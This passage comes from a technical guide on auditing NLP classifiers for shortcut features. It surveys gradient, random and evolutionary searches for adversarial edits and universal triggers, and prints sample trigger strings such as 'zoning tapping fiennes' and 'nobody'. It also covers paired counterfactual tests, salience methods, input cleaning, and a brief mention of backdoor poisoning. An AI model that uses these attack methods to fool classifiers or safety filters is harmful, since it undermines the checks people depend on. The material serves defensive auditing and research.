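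The estimate can be badly wrong because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and a character can only be replaced whole. Suppose the loss is 0.5 + 0.8s − 1.2s² at a fraction s of the way from the old character to the new one. The slope at s = 0 is 0.8, so the estimate is that the loss will rise by 0.8. But the full replacement, at s = 1, lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which makes the correct label more likely.

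Changing a single character can greatly alter how a classifier represents a word internally. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the five words nearest to "loral" in the classifier's internal representation included "moral" and "coral" but not "local".

Models such as BERT add another difficulty because inserting a character can change all the tokens of a word, and no derivative corresponds to that edit.

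The usual remedy is to use the gradient only to shortlist candidates, then run the classifier on each and keep the one with the best measured loss.

### One string for many texts

A replacement that changes the label of one news story may depend on the rest of that story. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) instead looked for a *universal trigger*, a single short string that changes the prediction when added to any text.

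Wallace and colleagues' program starts by putting a string such as "the the the" in front of every text in a batch. It computes the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants, averaged over the batch. If **e** is the embedding of a trigger token and **g** is the average gradient at that token, the program finds the vocabulary entries whose embeddings **e′** give the lowest values of (**e′** − **e**) · **g**. It measures the true loss for each of these candidates, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats the process for the other tokens and further batches. They found that measuring several candidates greatly improved the results.

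For film reviews, the researchers barred the search from using words on a list of sentiment terms. Adding the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" lowered an older recurrent network's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They measured accuracy on reviews not used in the search, so the trigger was not just fitted to particular texts.

They also searched for four-character strings against a model that builds its word vectors from characters. Adding "u^{b" in front of positive reviews lowered accuracy from 89.1% to 51.5%, and adding "m&s~" in front of negative ones lowered it from 90.1% to 52.2%. Both strings leave every word of the review intact, so they don't work by breaking words up. The second string pushes reviews towards "positive", so the classifier can't simply have learned to associate every odd string with a bad film.

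The clearest link to dataset artefacts came from natural language inference. Adding "nobody" to the start of the hypothesis lowered one model's accuracy on SNLI's entailment examples from 89.5% to 0.03%. The accuracy of another model, which the search had not used, fell from 90.9% to 0.5%. Wallace and colleagues then ranked the words in SNLI hypotheses by PMI with each label, as Gururangan and colleagues had done, and found that "nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction. They also tried other words with a high PMI for contradiction, chosen without any search, and "tv" alone reduced one model's entailment accuracy to 1.5%.

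A changed label is much harder to justify for "tv" than for "nobody". A reader might take "nobody" in front of a sentence as a clumsy negation, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer.

Adding any word can lower a classifier's accuracy, so the triggers a search finds need to be compared with random words. In *Unpacking the Resilience of SNLI Contradiction Examples to Attacks*, Verma and Agarwal (2024) used the gradients of an older model to find triggers, then tested them on ELECTRA-small, a relative of BERT. The table shows ELECTRA-small's accuracy.

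| Correct label | No added word | Random word | Trigger word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 90.2% | 71.2% | 25.8% |
| Neutral | 86.7% | 84.0% | 25.8% |
| Contradiction | 91.1% | 91.6% | 83.6% |

On entailment examples, random words account for 19 of the 64 points lost. Most of the extra errors they caused were "neutral" predictions, which is not unreasonable, since an added word can introduce something the premise doesn't mention. On neutral examples, random words did almost nothing, so nearly all of the 61-point drop came from the choice of trigger. Those choices reflect the training data. For example, 96% of the SNLI hypotheses that contain "cats", one of the triggers for neutral examples, are contradictions.

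Contradiction examples were hard to change in both studies, and the two explanations offered may both be right. Verma and Agarwal attribute the difficulty to words such as "nobody", which many of these examples already contain and an added word can't remove. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models predict entailment when premise and hypothesis share many words, and a fixed string can't create that overlap.

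### Searching without data, and triggers that transfer

Wallace and colleagues' search needs a batch of texts from the task. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Natural Language Processing Models via Universal Adversarial Texts* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that one text is often enough, and that the attacker can make it up. The search still needs the model's weights.

The gradient for a single text is unreliable because a tiny change to the text can alter it. Li, Liu and colleagues therefore averaged the gradients over ten artificial variants of the text's embeddings, made either by adding a little random noise or by scaling the embeddings down in steps towards zero. In most of their tests, the resulting triggers were at least half as effective as those from a search with a full batch. However, the search without data sometimes failed completely, as it did against one convolutional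 network trained on Yelp reviews, where the search with data always succeeded.

The trigger words found for the target label "Business" in a news-topic classifier included two that few auditors would have looked for, "quickinfo" and "hellip". In the training data, "quickinfo" appeared 1,813 times and "hellip" 80 times, both only in business stories. "Quickinfo" probably comes from links to share prices, and "hellip" is the web code for an ellipsis. Both look like the leftover markup that a character inventory turns up, but the search also showed that a trained classifier responded to them.

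Li, Liu and colleagues also tested whether triggers found on one model work on others. They trained different networks on top of frozen pretrained embeddings from GloVe, FastText or BERT. Because some models are easier to fool than others, they divided a trigger's success rate on a new model by the success rate of a search run directly on that model. On Yelp reviews, triggers found with FastText embeddings scored 0.8 on a convolutional network with the same embeddings and zero on one with GloVe embeddings.

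The explanation is plausible, because the two FastText models receive the same vector for each trigger word. On film reviews the pattern was less clear. Triggers transferred almost as well between FastText and GloVe as within each, with scores of 0.7 to 1.0, but hardly at all from either to BERT. An attacker who knows which public model a company started from may therefore be able to find a trigger on a copy of that model before querying the company's classifier. However, these experiments used frozen embeddings, and fine-tuning all the weights could weaken the effect.

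### People searching with software

Automatic search works best when the correct label is sure to stay the same, as when a program adds a bar to a review. In other tasks, someone has to read each edited text to check its label. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, combined human judgement with a search tool. Their classifier blocked story continuations in which someone got hurt.

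On ordinary stories, filtering with the classifier cut the share of continuations that contained an injury from about 2.4% to an estimated 0.003%. The estimate has a large margin of error because it rests on only two missed injuries among 2,447. The classifier achieved this partly by being very cautious, rejecting about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

At a failure rate of 0.003%, a tester would have to read about 33,000 random filtered continuations to find one failure. Contractors who wrote and edited stories to fool the classifier found one every 20 minutes, or every 13 minutes with a tool that suggested edits. The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients, and when a contractor clicked on a word, it listed replacements ranked by how much each would lower the injury score. A language model proposed the replacements so that they would fit the sentence.

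The larger comparison is more reliable than an early test with a single contractor, which had suggested that the tool made the search ten times as fast. After the team had trained the classifier on examples found this way, contractors needed 44 minutes per failure without the tool and 26 with it. The tool made the search 1.7 times as fast in this case and 1.5 times as fast in the other, which the team later rounded to twofold.

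Many of these failures were not shortcuts. In one, a character fires repeatedly and says, "Say hello to my brother Advik in Inferno", which implies a death without mentioning one. The classifier may have missed the implication. Ziegler and colleagues also let contractors write continuations that the story generator was unlikely to produce, so the two rates measure different things. The project is good evidence that failures can be easy to find even when the failure rate on random texts is very low, but it provides little evidence about stray symbols.

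### Character search without gradients

More recent character-level searches avoid gradients and measure the classifier's output directly. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, calculate how many edits such a search has to consider. A text of L characters has L places for a replacement or deletion and L + 1 for an insertion. With an alphabet of A characters, there are at most

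(A + 1) × (2L + 1)

ways to make one edit. For the longest texts in the AG News dataset, which have 844 characters, an alphabet of 96 gives 163,833. The number grows exponentially with the number of edits.

Their program, Charmer, first finds the most sensitive positions by putting a space at each of the 2L + 1 positions in turn, 1,689 in this example, and measuring the loss. It then tries every character at only those positions. Keeping 20 positions adds 1,940 queries, for a total of 3,629 instead of 163,833. Charmer makes the best edit and repeats the process until the label changes.

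On AG News, Charmer changed the label of 98.5% of the texts that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 3.7 edits. DeepWordBug changed 60.5%, with an average of 11.8 edits. Charmer also succeeded on more than 95% of texts against classifiers built on Llama 2, a far larger model than BERT.

Like the guided insertion of hyphens and apostrophes, Charmer finds a separate set of edits for each text, so its success rate doesn't measure how many shortcuts the classifier has learned. An auditor can still look for shortcuts by tallying the inserted characters by each text's original label. If Charmer often inserts a tilde when the correct label is "negative" but rarely when it is "positive", the tilde is worth scanning separately.

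### Evolutionary search

*Evolutionary search* also needs only the classifier's scores. The program starts with a population of random edits and ranks them by how close they come to changing the label. It combines the better ones, makes random changes to the results, and repeats this for several generations. Because it keeps many candidates at once, it is less likely than a step-by-step search to get stuck with a bad early choice.

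Boucher and colleagues used a version of this called differential evolution to place their invisible and look-alike characters. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), a study of attacks on automated fact-checking, applied the same method to BERT and limited the number of changes. The edits often hid the names and main verbs in a text, which suggests they worked by removing evidence.

A newer program, GAversary, replaces words rather than characters. Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, report that it lowered BERT's accuracy on film reviews from 84.2% to 19.5%, while BAE, an attack that takes its replacements from a language model, lowered it to 36.5%. But GAversary changed 21% of the words and used 133 queries per review, while BAE changed 14% and used 63, so some of GAversary's advantage comes from changing more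 words and making more queries. Its replacements can also be odd, as when it changed "naturally dramatic" to "naturally whopping" in one review.

GAversary also searches separately for each text, but the method is easy to adapt to finding shortcuts. Each member of the population could be a string of five symbols, scored by its average effect on 50 texts. With 60 strings and 20 generations, the search would take 60,000 queries. An exhaustive search over 2,000 characters would have to test 32 quadrillion strings of that length. Unlike a scan of single characters, the adapted method could find symbols that have an effect only in combination.

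### What a successful search proves

A successful search proves that the classifier changes its prediction for that input. Whether the search has found a shortcut depends on how general the effect is, in which direction it moves the prediction, and whether the correct label stayed the same.

As with a single symbol, a string suggests a shortcut if it shifts predictions for new texts of every class towards the same label more than random strings do. An edit that works in a single text is much weaker evidence, because a long text has more than 160,000 possible one-character edits and one of them may well work by accident. Heavy edits are even harder to interpret. The attacks in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) swap, delete, insert or replace 10% to 50% of the characters, which can destroy so many words that a wrong label is little evidence about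 any one character.

A string can also change the label of many inputs because it is genuine evidence for the new label. Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, repeated the trigger search on film reviews without excluding sentiment words. One of the strings it produced was "irredeemably disgusting garbage", which, like "awful", expresses a negative opinion.

Their experiment is more useful as a comparison of search methods. The gradient search lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 8.6%, and choosing the best of many random strings lowered it to 11.3%. The gap was wider on negative reviews, where accuracy was 9.3% with the gradient search and 20.3% with random strings. An auditor without access to gradients can still find strong triggers by random search.

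Tracing a trigger back to the training data makes the case for a shortcut much stronger, as "quickinfo" and "nobody" show. *VertAttack* (2024) cites a similar case from Cai and Cui, who found that a space before a comma could make a detector label machine-written text as human. A detector trained on data like HC3, where the human answers contain stray spaces, could plausibly learn to use the spacing. Other triggers are harder to trace. The trigger words that Li, Liu and colleagues found for their self-attention models had little association with the target label in the training data, so counting would not have ranked them as likely triggers.

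### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds few inputs that change the label is only weak evidence that a classifier is safe, because it might find many more under looser rules. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested classifiers protected by a spelling corrector. Attacks succeeded on 0.96% of texts under the rules that designers of such defences had assumed for attackers, and on 98.09% when the researchers relaxed one of those rules.

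A search also misses shortcuts that none of the changes it tries can trigger. For example, no fixed string can exploit the word overlap between a premise and its hypothesis. A scan that adds one character to the end of a text can miss a symbol that affects the label only at the start, or only when repeated fifty times in a row.

The method in *CERT-ED* (2024) can certify that no combination of insertions, deletions and replacements, up to a certain number, will change the label of a given text. A certificate for three character edits would guarantee that adding a single bar to that text doesn't change its label, but it wouldn't cover adding a row of fifty tildes.

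An auditor can test whether the search finds shortcuts by planting a rare symbol in one class of the training data, training a copy of the classifier on that data, and running the same search on the copy. If the search misses the planted symbol, its failure to find anything in the original classifier gives very little evidence that the original has no shortcuts.

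## Testing whether a classifier relies on a given symbol

Character counts and automatic searches produce lists of candidate symbols. To test whether a classifier relies on one of them, an auditor can change only that symbol in a text and compare the predictions before and after.

### Why an edit is better evidence than a correlation

Suppose 95% of the training reviews that contain a vertical bar are positive. The classifier may still not use the bar, because words like "wonderful" let it predict most of those labels. It will label most reviews with a bar as positive either way, so these predictions don't show whether it relies on the bar.

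Looking only at negative reviews is a better check. If the classifier mislabels 30% of those with a bar and 10% of those without, the bar may be the cause. But the bars may also come from a website whose users write mild, polite criticism, which would be harder to classify even without the bars.

A counterfactual edit, such as deleting only the symbol, keeps the author, subject and wording the same. If the prediction changes, the symbol made the difference. However, deleting a symbol attached to a word can also change the word's tokens, which could itself affect the prediction, so the auditor should compare the tokens before and after the edit.

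### The paired test

The removal half of the test has four steps:

1. Collect texts that contain the symbol and have the label associated with it. Held-out texts are better than training texts, whose labels the classifier may have memorised.
2. Record the predicted probability of that label, delete every copy of the symbol, and record the probability again.
3. Subtract the first probability from the second to get the shift d for each text.
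4. Average the shifts and compute t = d̄ / (s / √n), where d̄ is the average, s the standard deviation of the shifts and n the number of texts.

If the true average were zero, a t beyond about ±2 would occur less than 5% of the time with a few dozen texts or more. An auditor who tests many symbols needs a stricter threshold, as with the counts in a character inventory. Pairing makes the test sensitive because a review usually differs far less from its edited copy than from another review.

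For the insertion half of the test, the auditor repeats the single-symbol experiment described earlier, adding the symbol to texts of the other class and to fresh texts from another source. As a control, the auditor inserts a neutral symbol in the same place. The neutral symbol should appear equally often in each class of the training data and produce the same number of tokens as the symbol being tested. Eshuijs and colleagues applied the same idea by replacing the planted actors' names with random ones.

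The figures in the table below are invented. Each review appears in three versions, and the percentages are the average predicted probability of "positive".

| Reviews (invented data) | Number | No symbol | Neutral symbol | Bar | Bar minus neutral | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, with a bar originally | 40 | 86% | 87% | 93% | 6 points | 2.7 |
| Negative, bar inserted | 200 | 12% | 13% | 31% | 18 points | 8.5 |
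| From another website, bar inserted | 200 | 50% | 51% | 65% | 14 points | 7.9 |

Deleting the bar from the positive reviews lowers the probability by 7 points, from 93% to 86%. Adding the neutral symbol raises it by only one point in each row, so the bar's effect is not mainly due to the extra token. The second row is the most relevant to an attack, and the third shows that the bar also raises the probability in text from outside the website it came from.

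Removing the symbol and inserting it can give conflicting results. Removal may have no effect because a double space from the same export script still identifies the source, or because the review is full of praise. Insertion may have no effect if the classifier uses the symbol only in its usual place or next to a particular word.

Probabilities can also hide an effect when the classifier is very confident. If deleting a symbol cuts the gap between the logits from 6 to 4, the probability falls only from 99.8% to 98.2%, but the same drop in the logit gap could reverse the label of a borderline text. Recording the change in the logit gap as well avoids this problem.

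### Automating the search and the edits

Ravuru and Srivastava built a pipeline, UNMASK, that proposes candidate patterns and runs the removal half of the test without human annotators. On the inference dataset MultiNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes patterns. It writes each as a line of Python that returns true or false for any example.
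2. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. Removing duplicates and broken rules reduced 625 proposals to 172.
3. A program looks for associations between rules and labels in 70% of the examples and repeats the test on the other 30%. It then picks ten rules, weighing the strength of the association against how often the rule applies and how well it predicts the label.
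4. A screening step takes examples that match a rule but have a different label from the one the rule predicts. The classifier must choose the predicted label more often on these than on examples without the pattern.
5. GPT-4o edits matching examples to remove the pattern. The program accepts an edit only if the rule now returns false and Qwen3-32B, without seeing the original label, still arrives at it. GPT-4o can revise a rejected edit up to three times.

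A classifier counts as relying on a pattern if removing the pattern lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01. By this standard, as noted earlier, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The table gives six examples.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Average shift, BERT | Counted as used by |
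|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | 188 | −13.2 points | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 points | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 points | Both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 78 | −6.8 points | BERT |
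| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 points | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 points | Neither |

All ten patterns had passed the screening step on both models. Screening alone would therefore have suggested that RoBERTa used all ten, but the edits supported only six.

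### The pattern with an odds ratio of 10

The last pattern in the table has the strongest association with its label, yet neither model was counted as using it. Ravuru and Srivastava present this as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern. The general point is sound, but this pattern is a poor example. BERT's average shift was −7.4 points, larger than for two patterns it was counted as using. The difference is that only 27 edited pairs were available for this pattern, because it occurs in just 1% of contradictions.

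With so few pairs, the test could easily miss an effect of that size. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate a 34% chance of detecting it, apparently at a threshold of 0.05. At the pipeline's threshold of 0.01, the chance would be about 15%, and raising it to 80% would take roughly 120 pairs. The result therefore does not settle whether BERT uses the pattern. Removal tests on rare symbols will often have too few pairs as well, but an auditor can insert a symbol into as many texts as necessary.

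### How clean the edits are

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted edits, half from MultiNLI and half from the toxic-comment dataset CivilComments. The original label was still correct for 94 of them, and the pattern was gone from 98. Most of the label errors were subtle, such as an edit that weakened "never" to "rarely".

These checks don't ensure that an edit changes only one thing. When a text matches several rules, GPT-4o tries to remove all the matching patterns at once. In one example, the premise describes pagoda-shaped temples in Nepal, and the hypothesis denies that temples can have that form "because no one knows this construction style". The edit removed four patterns, so the resulting shift doesn't show which of them mattered. Ravuru and Srivastava treat such a shift as an upper limit on each pattern's own effect.

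The same edit replaced "neither" and "no one" with "cannot" and "unknown". The hypothesis is still a denial, but the negation rule no longer matches it because "cannot" is not one of the rule's 21 words. The list also omits "nobody", the word most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI. The measured shift of 7.9 points may therefore understate how much BERT relies on negation in general.

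On CivilComments, both models counted as using all ten patterns when the edits removed overlapping patterns together. In a stricter version that removed one pattern at a time, the only exception was that BERT no longer counted as using interjections. Six of the ten patterns contain words for religious, racial or other identity groups. Removing religious words lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by an average of 43 percentage points, though some of those edits will also have removed insults.

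### Why no sentiment pattern counted as used

UNMASK also selected ten patterns from each of two film-review datasets, SST-2 (short sentences) and IMDB. Each pattern was a list of sentiment words, such as "stupid", "crap", "sucks" and "terrible". There were enough texts to test five of the SST-2 patterns and eight of the IMDB patterns. BERT did not count as using any of them, and the average shifts were 0.3 points on SST-2 and 0.7 on IMDB.

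Ravuru and Srivastava think the test was right to reject sentiment words as shortcuts, because reviewers use them to express what the classifier is supposed to detect. In an appendix, they go further and describe the words as correlations that the models "have learned to ignore".

A simpler explanation is that the edits express the same opinion in other words, since an edited negative review must still be negative. If "terrible" becomes "dreadful", the rule returns false and the label is unchanged, but the classifier receives equivalent evidence. The instructions to GPT-4o forbid replacing listed words with synonyms, but neither automatic check looks for synonyms, and the human audit covered no sentiment edits.

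The toxicity results also count against the first interpretation. If the test reliably rejected words that express the label, it should have rejected insults, which express toxicity roughly as "terrible" expresses negative sentiment. Yet removing words like "idiot" and "stupid" lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, the largest shift of all. The null result in sentiment could arise partly because a long IMDB review usually contains plenty of other evidence, and partly because a very confident prediction hardly changes even when the logits do.

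The result shows that BERT's predictions didn't depend on those exact words when the rest of the review conveyed the same opinion, but BERT may still use sentiment words. A more direct way to test this would be to delete "terrible" without replacing it and measure the shift in the logits. Such a removal test is much easier to interpret for a stray symbol like a vertical bar than for a word, because the bar has no synonyms and expresses no opinion.

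### What the rules cannot express

Each UNMASK rule must return true or false from the characters of the text, so the method can't test shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the discovery stage to a dataset of human preferences between chatbot answers, none of 95 candidate rules survived in one part of the data. They note that this part may have no surface regularities, or may have some that their rules can't express.

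Even simple rules can miss cases. The negation rule splits the hypothesis at spaces and compares the pieces with lower-case words, so it misses "Never" at the start of a sentence and "nothing" directly before a full stop.

A rule for a rare symbol is easy to write, but the proposals are unlikely to include one because the prompt's instructions are to propose patterns that recur in at least a few of the examples shown. If a symbol occurs in 48 of 10,000 texts, a batch of 40 has less than a 2% chance of containing it at least twice. An auditor who has made a character inventory can write the rule by hand and use only the testing stage.

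### What salience methods measure

A salience method scores every token in a text by its influence on the prediction, so the auditor doesn't need to suspect a particular symbol first. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, compared four common types:

- The *gradient* method takes the gradient for a token's embedding and reduces it to one score, either the mean of its numbers or its length as a vector (the square root of the sum of their squares).
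- *Gradient times input* multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.
- *Integrated gradients* averages the gradients at many points on a straight line from a blank baseline to the real text, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two. It addresses the problem that gradients can shrink to almost nothing when a classifier fits its data well.
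- *LIME*, the word-deletion method mentioned earlier, fits a simple linear model to the predictions for many altered copies of the text.

A token can rank first under one formula for turning gradients into scores and last under another. Suppose a token's embedding has two numbers, 0.4 and 0.3, and the gradient is 3 for the first and −4 for the second. The length of the gradient is 5, its mean is −0.5, and gradient times input is 1.2 − 1.2, or zero. Bastings and colleagues give an example from a film review, where the word "eastwood" scored highest by gradient length and lowest by gradient times input.

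Asking people which words matter can't settle such disagreements because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out, human annotations alone don't reveal what a model relies on. A fair test requires already knowing what the classifier relies on. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) mostly use small networks they build by hand, such as one where one feature cancels the effect of another. Bastings and colleagues instead trained ordinary classifiers on data with a planted shortcut.

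### Testing salience methods with planted shortcuts

Bastings and colleagues added nonsense tokens to the vocabulary and inserted them into copies of real texts, which made each dataset 20% larger. They used three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token determined the label. In the second, a token determined the label only if another was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, a blog post about the same work (Filippova and Ebert, 2022), gives an example of the third kind, "a charming and zeroa fun onea movie". It gets the negative label because "zeroa" comes before "onea", while a text with only one of the tokens keeps its original label.

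To confirm that the classifiers had learned the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens. Accuracy was at least 99.7% on every such test set, compared with 50% for classifiers trained on the original data. They then measured each method's precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that were planted. For a pair, they looked at the top two tokens. The table shows the results on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM.

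| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Gradient length was nearly perfect on BERT but found only about half of each pair in the LSTM. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. A method that works on one architecture may therefore not work on another, and a method that finds a single token may not find both tokens of a pair.

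Small changes in settings also had large effects. Taking the mean of the gradient instead of its length lowered single-token precision on BERT from 0.99 to 0.41. For integrated gradients, using the padding token instead of the mask token as the baseline lowered precision on ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14. Bastings and colleagues suggest that such choices explain why *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* reported a precision of only 12% to 13% for single planted tokens.

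Filippova and Ebert recommend gradient length for checking BERT classifiers that read a single text. The evidence is good for strong shortcuts, but each result comes from one training run, and the planted tokens predicted the label perfectly in about a sixth of the training texts. Natural artefacts are often weaker. Zhou and colleagues used SHAP, another salience method, on BERT classifiers trained on Yelp reviews with planted shortcuts. The scores of the shortcut tokens shrank as their link to the label weakened, so a weak shortcut may not stand out from ordinary words.

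An auditor can repeat the planting test on a copy of the classifier, using a symbol about as rare as the suspected ones. If the salience method misses the planted symbol, its failure to flag other symbols is not good evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on them.

### Why a high score is not enough

A high salience score can show that a token matters to the classifier's prediction, but not that the token is a shortcut. *DBR* (2025), which proposes a way to train more robust classifiers, selects the tokens with the highest integrated-gradients scores in each text and treats them as shortcuts. In a negative review, these tokens could easily include "awful", which the classifier should use.

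Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a model which has processed a sentence properly may store its conclusion at the final token, such as a full stop. Their head-based method could then give the full stop a high score even though it only collected evidence from the words before it. Inserting a full stop into other texts would help to show whether the classifier relies on the mark itself, because a mark that only collects evidence shouldn't push every text towards the same label.

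Salience scores are therefore most useful for choosing which symbols to put through the paired test. Collecting the highest-scoring tokens from many texts and grouping them by predicted label gives a list of candidates similar to the one from a character inventory, but based on the trained model.

### Attention entropy as a warning sign

Mateos Salles and colleagues propose another warning sign. Entropy measures how evenly an attention head spreads its weights a₁, a₂, ... over the tokens:

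H = −Σ aᵢ log₂ aᵢ.

If an attention head divides its attention evenly among eight tokens, the entropy of that distribution is 3 bits. If it gives half its attention to one token and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, the entropy falls to 2.4 bits. A classifier that concentrates on a planted date should therefore have lower entropy on texts with dates. Mateos Salles and colleagues suggest investigating a dataset if the entropy for one class is consistently below 95% of the entropy for the other.

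The evidence in the paper is thin. It covers one attention head in the smallest model and the same two film reviews in four settings. One review is positive and contains one or more planted dates, and the other is negative and contains none. The entropy for the first was 87% to 94% of that for the second.

The two reviews also differ in length, which affects attention entropy. The version with a single date has about 190 tokens as printed, and the negative review has about 300. Even attention would give entropies of 7.6 and 8.2 bits, a ratio of 92%, so the shorter review would fall below the 95% threshold even if the head paid no special attention to the date. The measured ratio in the single-date test at LoRA rank 64 was also 92%, so length alone could account for it.

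A head may also concentrate on a word that is relevant to the label, such as "dull" in a short negative review. Comparing the review with a date inserted against the same review with a neutral token sequence of equal length would remove the effect of length. But a drop in entropy would show only where the head attends, so the auditor would still need to check whether the prediction changes.

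## Removing a shortcut and measuring the result

Once the paired test has shown that a classifier relies on the vertical bar, its developers can clean the text before it reaches the model, repair the training data, or change how they train the model. They can also try to prove mathematically that small edits won't change a label. Each option has drawbacks, and most leave an attacker some other way to change the prediction.

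### Cleaning characters before the tokeniser

Cleaning the text needs no new labels, and it works best against characters that honest writers rarely use. The usual first step is Unicode normalisation, which replaces different codes for the same character with a single one. The NFKC form also converts full-width letters to ordinary ones, so it would undo an edit that made Laya lose 71% of its correct answers. It doesn't change zero-width spaces or Cyrillic look-alikes, which need separate steps.

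| Edit | Cleaning step | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full-width letters | NFKC normalisation | "x²" becomes "x2" |
| Zero-width and direction characters | Delete them | Splits some emoji and alters Persian spelling |
| Cyrillic look-alikes | Replace each with its Latin double | Damages genuine Russian text |
| Combining accents | Separate accents from letters and delete them | "résumé" becomes "resume" |
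| Letter hidden by a backspace | Delete the backspace and the letter before it | Almost none |

A program can leave most Russian text unchanged by replacing look-alike letters only in words that mix alphabets. The backspace step has to run before BERT's tokeniser, because the tokeniser deletes the backspace but not the character it was meant to erase.

None of these steps changes an ordinary apostrophe or tilde. Formento and colleagues instead tested deleting all punctuation, which turns "withou't" back into "without". Without retraining, this lowered accuracy on unattacked texts by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model and dataset. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 83.8% to 81.2%. After further fine-tuning on text without punctuation, the loss was 0.6 points on film reviews, 1.4 on MultiNLI and 1.3 on SNLI.

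Deleting only the marks inside words lowered the score by at most 2.8 points, but an attacker can get around this by putting a space beside the mark. Exempting apostrophes and hyphens reduced the drop to at most 0.4 points but left the classifier vulnerable to the attack, which uses those two marks.

Formento and colleagues count a model that receives no punctuation as secured, but an attacker can still break a word with a space, as in "withou t". Deleting punctuation also damages some ordinary text, turning "we're" into "were" and "4/10" into "410". Replacing each mark with a space avoids those mergers but turns "withou't" into "withou t", so neither rule works for every word.

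### Rejecting texts with poor grammar

The same researchers tested a grammar checker, LanguageTool, as a filter in front of the classifier. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

| Dataset | No attack | Apostrophes, no checker | Apostrophes, with checker | Letter edits, with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 83.8% | 19.6% | 65.6% | 77.8% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 12.2% | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| SNLI | 91.2% | 10.2% | 52.4% | 69.4% |
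| QNLI | 91.2% | 27.6% | 55.4% | 74.0% |
| QQP | 90.4% | 47.0% | 62.8% | 79.6% |

The checker helped a great deal, but on every dataset it stopped letter edits better than apostrophes. It was better still against commas, which left accuracy on film reviews at 80.0%. It probably catches commas more reliably than apostrophes because a comma inside a word is nearly always an error, while an apostrophe often belongs there. A filter that rejects poor grammar also rejects text from honest writers who make mistakes, and these accuracy figures don't include those rejections.

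### Why training and use need the same cleaning

In two of the arXiv benchmarks, every human abstract contained a double space. A detector trained on the raw files could learn that a text without one is machine-written. If its operators then removed double spaces only from incoming texts, it could label every human abstract machine-written. Cleaning only the training data is also a mistake, because incoming texts will still contain broken words, as well as symbols that were absent from the training data.

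Mateos Salles (2026), in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, measured a similar mismatch with paraphrased film reviews. No one had planted anything in these reviews.

| Classifier | Originals in training and testing | Paraphrases in both | Trained on paraphrases, tested on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 79.7% | 76.9% | 76.1% |
| DialoGPT-medium | 78.7% | 78.6% | 59.4% |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 86.0% | 85.5% | 86.3% |

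The mismatch barely affected two of the classifiers but lowered the third's score by 19 points. A change to the training text that looks harmless may therefore still make a classifier perform worse in use.

### Deleting or balancing the artefact

Deleting a symbol from the training data does not remove any other traces of the same source, such as the line breaks in the arXiv abstracts. Balancing the data keeps the symbol but removes its link with the label.

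The rare symbol in the earlier example occurred in 40 positive and 8 negative reviews. Adding it to 32 randomly chosen negative reviews makes the counts equal and lowers the odds ratio from 5 to 1. Discarding 32 of the positive reviews that contain it would have nearly the same effect on the ratio, but would waste labelled data and leave only 16 examples of the symbol. The added symbols should go in the same positions as the original ones, because otherwise a symbol at the end of a text, for example, could still predict "positive".

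Both repairs work only if someone has already found the symbol. He, Xu and colleagues report in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation* that planted triggers are highly correlated with their target labels, so counting may find even a deliberately planted symbol.

### Paraphrasing away planted tokens

Rewriting every training text might remove symbols that nobody has noticed. In 2025, Mateos Salles and colleagues warned that paraphrasers and grammar checkers can mistake planted names and numbers for real content. But *Paraphrasing Away Malicious Tokens*, a workshop paper from the same year, called paraphrasing "a partial defense" against easy cases.

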